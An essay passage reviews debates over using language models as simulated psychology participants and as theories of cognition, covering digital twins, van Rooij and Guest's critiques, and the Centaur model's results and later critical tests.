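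Replications of whole experiments have had more mixed results. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 studies with GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyse six of them because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. They reproduced the original result in three of the other eight. Cui and colleagues later repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, one effect depends on something else, as when swapping the whip for a blade of grass matters more to older people than to younger ones. Many psychological theories are about this kind of dependence.

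### Simulating particular people

A digital twin is a language model that imitates one real person, using information about that person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The twins matched about 69% of their person's answers to a large social survey. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the twins did 85% as well as the people did. Twins that had only demographic information did 71% as well.

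*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is much less encouraging. It compares twins with their human originals on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies and finds an average correlation of only about 0.2. In September, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins still don't replicate the views of the people they are based on.

High accuracy and a low correlation can occur together. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees will be right 90% of the time without containing any information about its person. The correlation rises only if the twin captures how that person differs from everyone else. The correlation therefore matters more to psychologists who study individual differences, and 0.2 is low.

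### Pilot studies and mixed samples

Most defenders don't propose to drop human participants. Jacy Anthis and colleagues (2025) call simulation a promising method with problems that researchers can solve, and recommend it for now for pilot and exploratory studies. One team mentioned in Nautilus spent $2,125 on exploratory research with simulated participants, and estimated that human ones would have cost $375,000. Even Schröder and colleagues, who tell psychologists not to use language models as participants, accept them for pilot testing and for refining materials.

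A study from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem shows what replacing participants with a language model might look like. 冯 (2026) reports in *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* that Rotem Monsa and colleagues had GPT-4 write personality questionnaires and predict the answers before giving the questionnaires to 600 people. GPT-4 predicted both the average answers and the correlations between answers to different questions with high accuracy. The researchers expect weaker results in other languages and cultures.

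Researchers can also mix human and simulated answers. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* suggests that those who need word ratings could collect five human judgments per word instead of ten and combine them with a model's. The human judgments also serve as a check on the model.

Statisticians have a way to do this without inheriting the model's bias. Suppose researchers question $n$ people who have digital twins, and also have twins of a much larger group of $N$ people whom they never question. They can estimate the average answer as

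$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n).$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the average answer of the people the researchers questioned, $\bar{f}_n$ is the average for those people's twins, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the average for the larger group's twins. The researchers choose the weight $\lambda$. If all twins are wrong by the same amount, the error cancels out.

With a very large $N$ and the best choice of $\lambda$, using twins multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. If $\rho$ is 0.2, a study that would need 100 participants without twins needs 96 with them. If $\rho$ is 0.7, it needs about half as many. Dillion's 0.95 can't be used as $\rho$ because it measures agreement across scenarios, not across people.

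This partly answers an objection from Jacqueline Harding and colleagues, which Schröder and colleagues repeat, that if researchers have to validate a simulation with human data anyway, they could just use that data. A small human sample can make a large simulated one useful, but only when the model is good enough, and digital twins mostly aren't yet.

### What psychologists might stop studying

In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2026), M.J. Crockett and Lisa Messeri warn that even accurate simulated participants could narrow research while making its findings seem more general than they are. Nautilus explains their reasoning by noting that when psychologists began to recruit participants online, they gravitated towards tasks that people can do on a computer, and towards people who have one. Researchers can only validate simulated participants against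 existing data, which come largely from such tasks, so this method would push psychologists further in that direction.

This is especially a problem for pilot studies. If a model wrongly predicts that an idea won't work, the researcher may drop it, and nobody finds out that the model was wrong. The Nautilus article's writer once helped develop a way of studying language through eye movements, at a time when almost no data existed from which a model could have predicted the results.

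*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique correct but incomplete. It mainly argues that language models can also make it cheaper to study people whom psychologists rarely reach, as long as researchers use the models as tools and check the results with humans. Both the critique and the reply could be right, and which effect is larger will probably depend on whether researchers spend the money they save on harder studies or on more of the studies they already do.

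### Dehumanisation and other harms

Van Rooij and Guest rest the charge of dehumanisation on two papers. In *Pygmalion Displacement* (2023), Lelia Erscoi, Annelies Kleinherenbrink and Guest argue that humanising AI can dehumanise women. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2024), Emily Bender objects, among other things, to the habit of describing minds as computers, so her paper is an awkward source for van Rooij and Guest, who are computationalists.

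The paper could argue more directly that people who take part in a study can surprise the researcher, and that replacing them with simulations takes that chance away from the group being simulated. Dillion and colleagues point out that most models represent Americans over 65 and very religious people poorly, and can't simulate the Hadza of Tanzania, whose culture is missing from the training data. If a government consulted simulated citizens, such groups would lose their say, in addition to being poorly represented or missing in the data.

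The article's opening paragraph also raises ecological damage, hidden labour and discrimination, but gives no figures. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2024, citing other authors, that replacing people with AI requires ever more hidden workers who are badly paid and badly treated. These are reasons to object to the AI industry, and perhaps to refuse to use its products, but they apply to any use of a language model and have no bearing on whether a silicon sample is accurate.

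Guest and van Rooij went further in October 2025. The abstract of *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists* lists the displacement of participants by "opaque AI products" among the practices it opposes, and ends with the claim that "contemporary AI is research misconduct". Misconduct is a fair word for passing off simulated answers as human ones, which is fabrication, but a strange word for trying out a questionnaire on a language model before giving it to people, and reporting having done so.

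## Treating an AI system as a theory of the mind

Van Rooij and Guest's second warning is that even a language model that answered every questionnaire exactly as people do wouldn't explain why people answer that way. Psychologists could use the model as a stand-in for people, but they would still want that explanation.

### Tide tables and clocks

People could predict the tides long before anyone could explain them by the pull of the moon. Sailors still use tide tables, which list a water level for each date and time but don't explain why the water rises and falls. Van Rooij and Guest take this example from the philosopher Robert Cummins and argue that a huge table of what people do in each situation would not explain cognition either.

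One could reply that a neural network is more than a table because researchers can compare its internal workings with a brain. In a typical comparison, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to people in a scanner. They measure how similar the activity is for different pictures, both in the network and in a region of the brain, and then correlate the two patterns of similarity.

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that a high correlation does not reveal a shared mechanism. They imagine a clockwork clock and a digital clock in identical cases. Both show the right time, but nobody could learn how the cogs work by studying the microchip. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different mechanisms can do the same job. Van Rooij and Guest add that you could even correlate parts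 of one clock with parts of the other.

### The success-to-truth inference

Let $P$ be "the model's behaviour or internal activity correlates with human data" and $Q$ be "the model works the way people do". The success-to-truth inference then looks like this:

$$Q \rightarrow P, \qquad P, \qquad \text{therefore } Q.$$

This is affirming the consequent, which is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. If the digital clock had the same mechanism as the clockwork one, it would show the same time. It does show the same time, but it has a different mechanism. Replacing the first premise with $P \rightarrow Q$ makes the argument valid, but the clocks are a counterexample to this new premise.

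Guest and Martin find hints of the fallacy in published work. For example, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) say that networks provide "a suitable computational basis for visual processing in the brain". Guest and Martin also think researchers are lenient about networks' failures. When a network labels a panda a gibbon because of pixel changes that people can't see, researchers tend to say the network needs adjusting, and rarely that it was never like a person.

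But few scientists think that a good fit proves a theory. They think it supports one, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy. So it is more useful to ask how much support a good fit gives. Say a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a network works like human vision ($M$). She expects a good fit ($F$) with probability 0.9 if it does, and 0.6 if it works in some other way. After seeing a good fit, she should believe $M$ with probability

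$$\Pr(M \mid F) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 0.14.$$

The fit has barely changed her confidence. If other mechanisms had only a 0.05 chance of fitting this well, the same result would have raised it to 0.67.

A good fit is therefore evidence, but weak evidence when many other mechanisms would fit too. Multiple realisability is one reason to expect this. Training is another, because a network adjusted to match human choices will probably match similar choices whatever its mechanism. Guest and Martin write that probabilistic inference is "subject to the same constraints" as deductive inference. They are right that the probabilities need some independent support, but that is no reason to ignore a good fit.

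Researchers can also look for data that would differ between rival mechanisms. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate multiple realisability with sorting, an example from van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio (2021). Many methods will put a list in order, and a brain, a computer or even a system of water pipes could carry them out. The methods all produce the same sorted list, but they take different amounts of time. When a list grows from 100 items to 1,000, bubble sort takes about 100 times as long, while merge sort takes only about 15 times as long. Timing can therefore rule out a method, although it can't show whether the sorter is made of neurons or pipes.

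### From tasks to capacities

Some researchers are much more optimistic about neural networks as theories. *Language models and psychological sciences* says that language models could explain an unprecedented range of cognitive processes. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* argues that networks can serve as explanatory mechanisms, and lists earlier networks that psychologists used to explain how people learn grammar and categories. The best argument for using networks this way is that they show what is possible. If a network learns some part of grammar just by predicting the next word, then a learner doesn't need built-in rules for that part, even if children learn it differently.

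Van Rooij and Guest reject even this modest version for models of laboratory tasks. They say a theory of cognition has to offer a possible explanation of at least one substantive capacity. Following van Rooij and Baggio, they define a capacity as a more or less reliable ability to turn one state into another, such as turning beliefs and preferences into decisions. In a common laboratory task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and try to win as much as they can. The experimenter has already settled what the options are, what matters and when to stop thinking, all of which someone deciding whether to change careers has to work out for themselves.

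This is a good reason not to call a model of the slot-machine task a theory of decision-making, but it seems too strict as a requirement for all theories. Prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles, doesn't explain how anyone comes up with the options either, but most psychologists would still call it a theory. A narrow theory can be good as long as its authors say how narrow it is.

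Van Rooij and Guest also doubt that anyone could simply extend the narrow models. They say that when researchers analyse how much computation existing models need, they find that the models are either tractable but limited to a narrow range of inputs, or general but intractable. A general model that would need millennia to make one decision can't describe people, who make decisions in seconds.

This argument works well against theories that state exactly what the mind computes. Its force is less clear against language models, which accept text on any subject and answer quickly. Van Rooij and Guest would say that a language model doesn't really have the general human capacity, but that claim relies on the Ingenia Theorem, and Guerzhoy's objection to the theorem applies here too.

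### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, the most ambitious recent attempt to model human behaviour in general. A foundation model of cognition is a single large model trained on data from many psychology experiments to predict human behaviour across tasks. Van Rooij and Guest don't discuss Centaur in the preprint or in the main text of the article, but Guest criticised the model in the press when it came out.

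Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions and every choice, and called the collection Psych-101. Then they trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training took about five days on a single processor.

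They held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tried Centaur on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table shows their scores converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to what a person actually did.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
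| A familiar game with flying carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from Psych-101 | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had such a model. They report that it also did well on six kinds of experiment outside Psych-101, including moral decisions and economic games.

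The comparison favours Centaur somewhat. Its prompt contains everything the participant has done so far, so it can adjust to that person's habits, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody. For the task with three slot machines, Binz and colleagues reused parameters from a task with two, and the specialised model did little better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. Psych-101 also includes tasks with more than three machines, so this test differed less from Centaur's training data than it sounds.

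The Llama column illustrates the tide-table argument well. Nobody built Llama as a theory of anything in psychology, yet on familiar experiments it came within a percentage point of models psychologists designed for those experiments.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play three games by itself, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. This is harder than predicting a person's next choice, because early mistakes can build up. In one slot-machine game, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another game, some simulated players repeated whatever choice had just been rewarded, some planned ahead, and some did a bit of both, as human players do.

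They then used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans. For 94 people playing the carpet game or an abstract version of it, Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's. A conventional cognitive model did much worse, but it has far fewer internal quantities to correlate with the scans. For five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage over Llama was tiny (an average difference in correlation of 0.007) and not significant in any single layer of the network. So these results give little reason to think Centaur and the brain share a mechanism.

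### "A red herring"

Reactions to Centaur were split. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model to do all these kinds of tasks as a human participant would. Ilia Sucholutsky, a computer scientist at New York University, was impressed that it clearly beat classical cognitive models. Guest called prediction "a red herring" here. She argued that Centaur's developers hadn't based it on any theory of cognition, so its success at predicting people revealed little about the mind.

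Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but hoped that it could serve as a benchmark for new ones. In the *Nature* article, Binz and colleagues leave the step from Centaur to a unified theory for future research. But they call Centaur a model of human cognition, and *Nature*'s readers could easily miss the difference between such a model and a theory.

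*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to that label and calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", since the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises Centaur's developers for assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that a mental process is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. As computationalists, van Rooij and Guest also think that different materials can carry out the same computation, so they can't object that Centaur isn't made of neurons. Their objection has to be that nobody knows which computation Centaur carries out, or whether people carry out the same one.

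### What later tests found

Several groups have since looked for situations in which Centaur and people behave differently. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but according to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur recalled up to 256. Its reaction times also differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

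That seems to conflict with the *Nature* article, where Centaur accounted for response times better than its rivals (87% of the variance, against 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models). But Binz and colleagues estimated how long people would hesitate from how uncertain Centaur's predictions were, rather than asking Centaur to predict the times. Their statistic also includes variance explained by stable differences between groups in the data, such as some participants being slow in general, if the statistical model includes those differences.

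The memory result is the more telling one. A language model can look back at every word in its prompt, so it doesn't need anything like human short-term memory. Psych-101 covers memory, so Centaur's defenders can't dismiss the test as unfair. The result shows that a model can make good predictions in 160 experiments with a very unhuman mechanism, though it doesn't show that Centaur is wrong about everything. In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, Bowers and colleagues still call Psych-101 a useful resource for training and testing language models.

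Musslick (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, asks whether Centaur can at least simulate participants, leaving aside whether it works the way their minds do. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and biologists still find it very useful. A simulator of people could be similarly useful if its behaviour matched the patterns found in experiments, including under new conditions. Musslick calls Centaur a significant step but concludes that it is not yet a reliable simulator. This conclusion conflicts with the results of the three games that Centaur played by itself, and shows that three games are weak evidence that it can simulate people.

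Researchers at Zhejiang University dispute the idea that Centaur responds to what questions mean, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*. Their study appeared in *National Science Open* in January 2026. As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Centaur often continued to fit people's choices after the researchers had removed the instructions or made them misleading. A person given different instructions would presumably do something different. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion* describes Centaur's behaviour as overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new situations. Centaur may get by without instructions because people's earlier choices are a strong guide to their next ones. Schröder's group found a similar insensitivity to meaning when they reworded moral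 scenarios. Live Science reported that Centaur's developers had not responded to the Zhejiang study.

More training might fix some of this. Richardson and colleagues describe a later analysis of how people and AI systems go about a task, as well as what they choose. Centaur behaved more like people than the most capable AI agents did, though researchers could still tell it apart from people. When researchers trained a model directly on these process measures, it became more human-like on the training tasks but hardly improved on new ones. This would be expected if training copies the surface features of each task, although a larger and more varied collection of tasks could still change the result. Binz told The New York Times in 2025 that the team was expanding its database fivefold.

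### Using a predictor to find a theory

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve an ordinary theory that a person can read, and that is a better answer to Guest than Centaur's scores.

Binz and colleagues took an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. They first used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three rules from the original study but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better).

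Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two simpler ones, counting the positive ratings and trusting the best expert. The new one-line formula scored 71.7, about as good as Centaur.

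Here a predictor that explains nothing helped people find a better candidate explanation. Tide tables can help in the same way, because a theorist can use them to find exactly where a theory of the tides goes wrong. So Guest is right that Centaur's predictions aren't a theory, but they aren't a distraction for someone looking for one.

The example also shows why the last step is difficult. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules instead of weighing up all the ratings. But both rules work by giving each expert a weight and adding up the results. Counting gives the experts equal weights, and trusting the best expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that the best one always outweighs the rest. Averaging the two scores gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and about 0.56, which is another way of weighing up all the ratings. The two descriptions predict exactly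 the same choices, so psychologists would need another kind of evidence to tell them apart, such as the order in which people look at the ratings.

### Explaining without building

Van Rooij and colleagues attribute much of the enthusiasm for such models to makeism, which they divide into three claims: that engineers can build cognition, that building it is enough to explain it, and (for some makeists) that nobody can explain it without building it. They trace the first claim to pioneers such as Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that there were already machines that think, learn and create.

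In BBC Science Focus' *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz comes close to the second claim when he calls models that reproduce what goes on in the mind one way to understand cognition. But he doesn't call them the only way, and his comments to The New York Times show that he doesn't consider a successful imitation a finished theory.

Van Rooij and colleagues reject makeism mainly because they think the Ingenia Theorem refutes the first claim. They don't need the theorem, because the second claim is implausible. People create new minds whenever they have children, but this doesn't explain how minds work. An artificial mind produced by training would also need explaining. It would be easier to study than a brain, though, because researchers could record everything inside it and rerun it with parts removed. Binz and colleagues hope to study Centaur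 this way and then test the resulting ideas on people.

Van Rooij and Guest recommend an alternative, non-makeism, which uses ideas from computer science to analyse theories. A researcher states precisely which problem a capacity solves, works out whether anything could solve it with realistic resources, and revises the theory if nothing could. Suppose a theory says that people decide what to believe by comparing every combination of their beliefs and choosing the most coherent one. If a person could accept or reject each of 50 beliefs, there would be about a quadrillion combinations, so nobody can be doing this literally. The researcher might propose instead that people only reconsider the beliefs currently in dispute. With ten of those, there are 1,024 combinations. The revised theory also makes a new prediction, that decisions get rapidly harder as more beliefs come into dispute.

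Non-makeists can still run simulations. Van Rooij and colleagues treat these as thought experiments that show what would follow if a theory were true, such as whether a proposed mechanism could produce a certain behaviour. They admit that this method is slow and usually leaves several theories viable.

The worst-case objection also applies to this method, because a problem that is intractable in general may be easy in the cases people face. But here the objection is useful, because anyone who defends a theory this way has to say which cases people face and why those are easy, and psychologists can then check.
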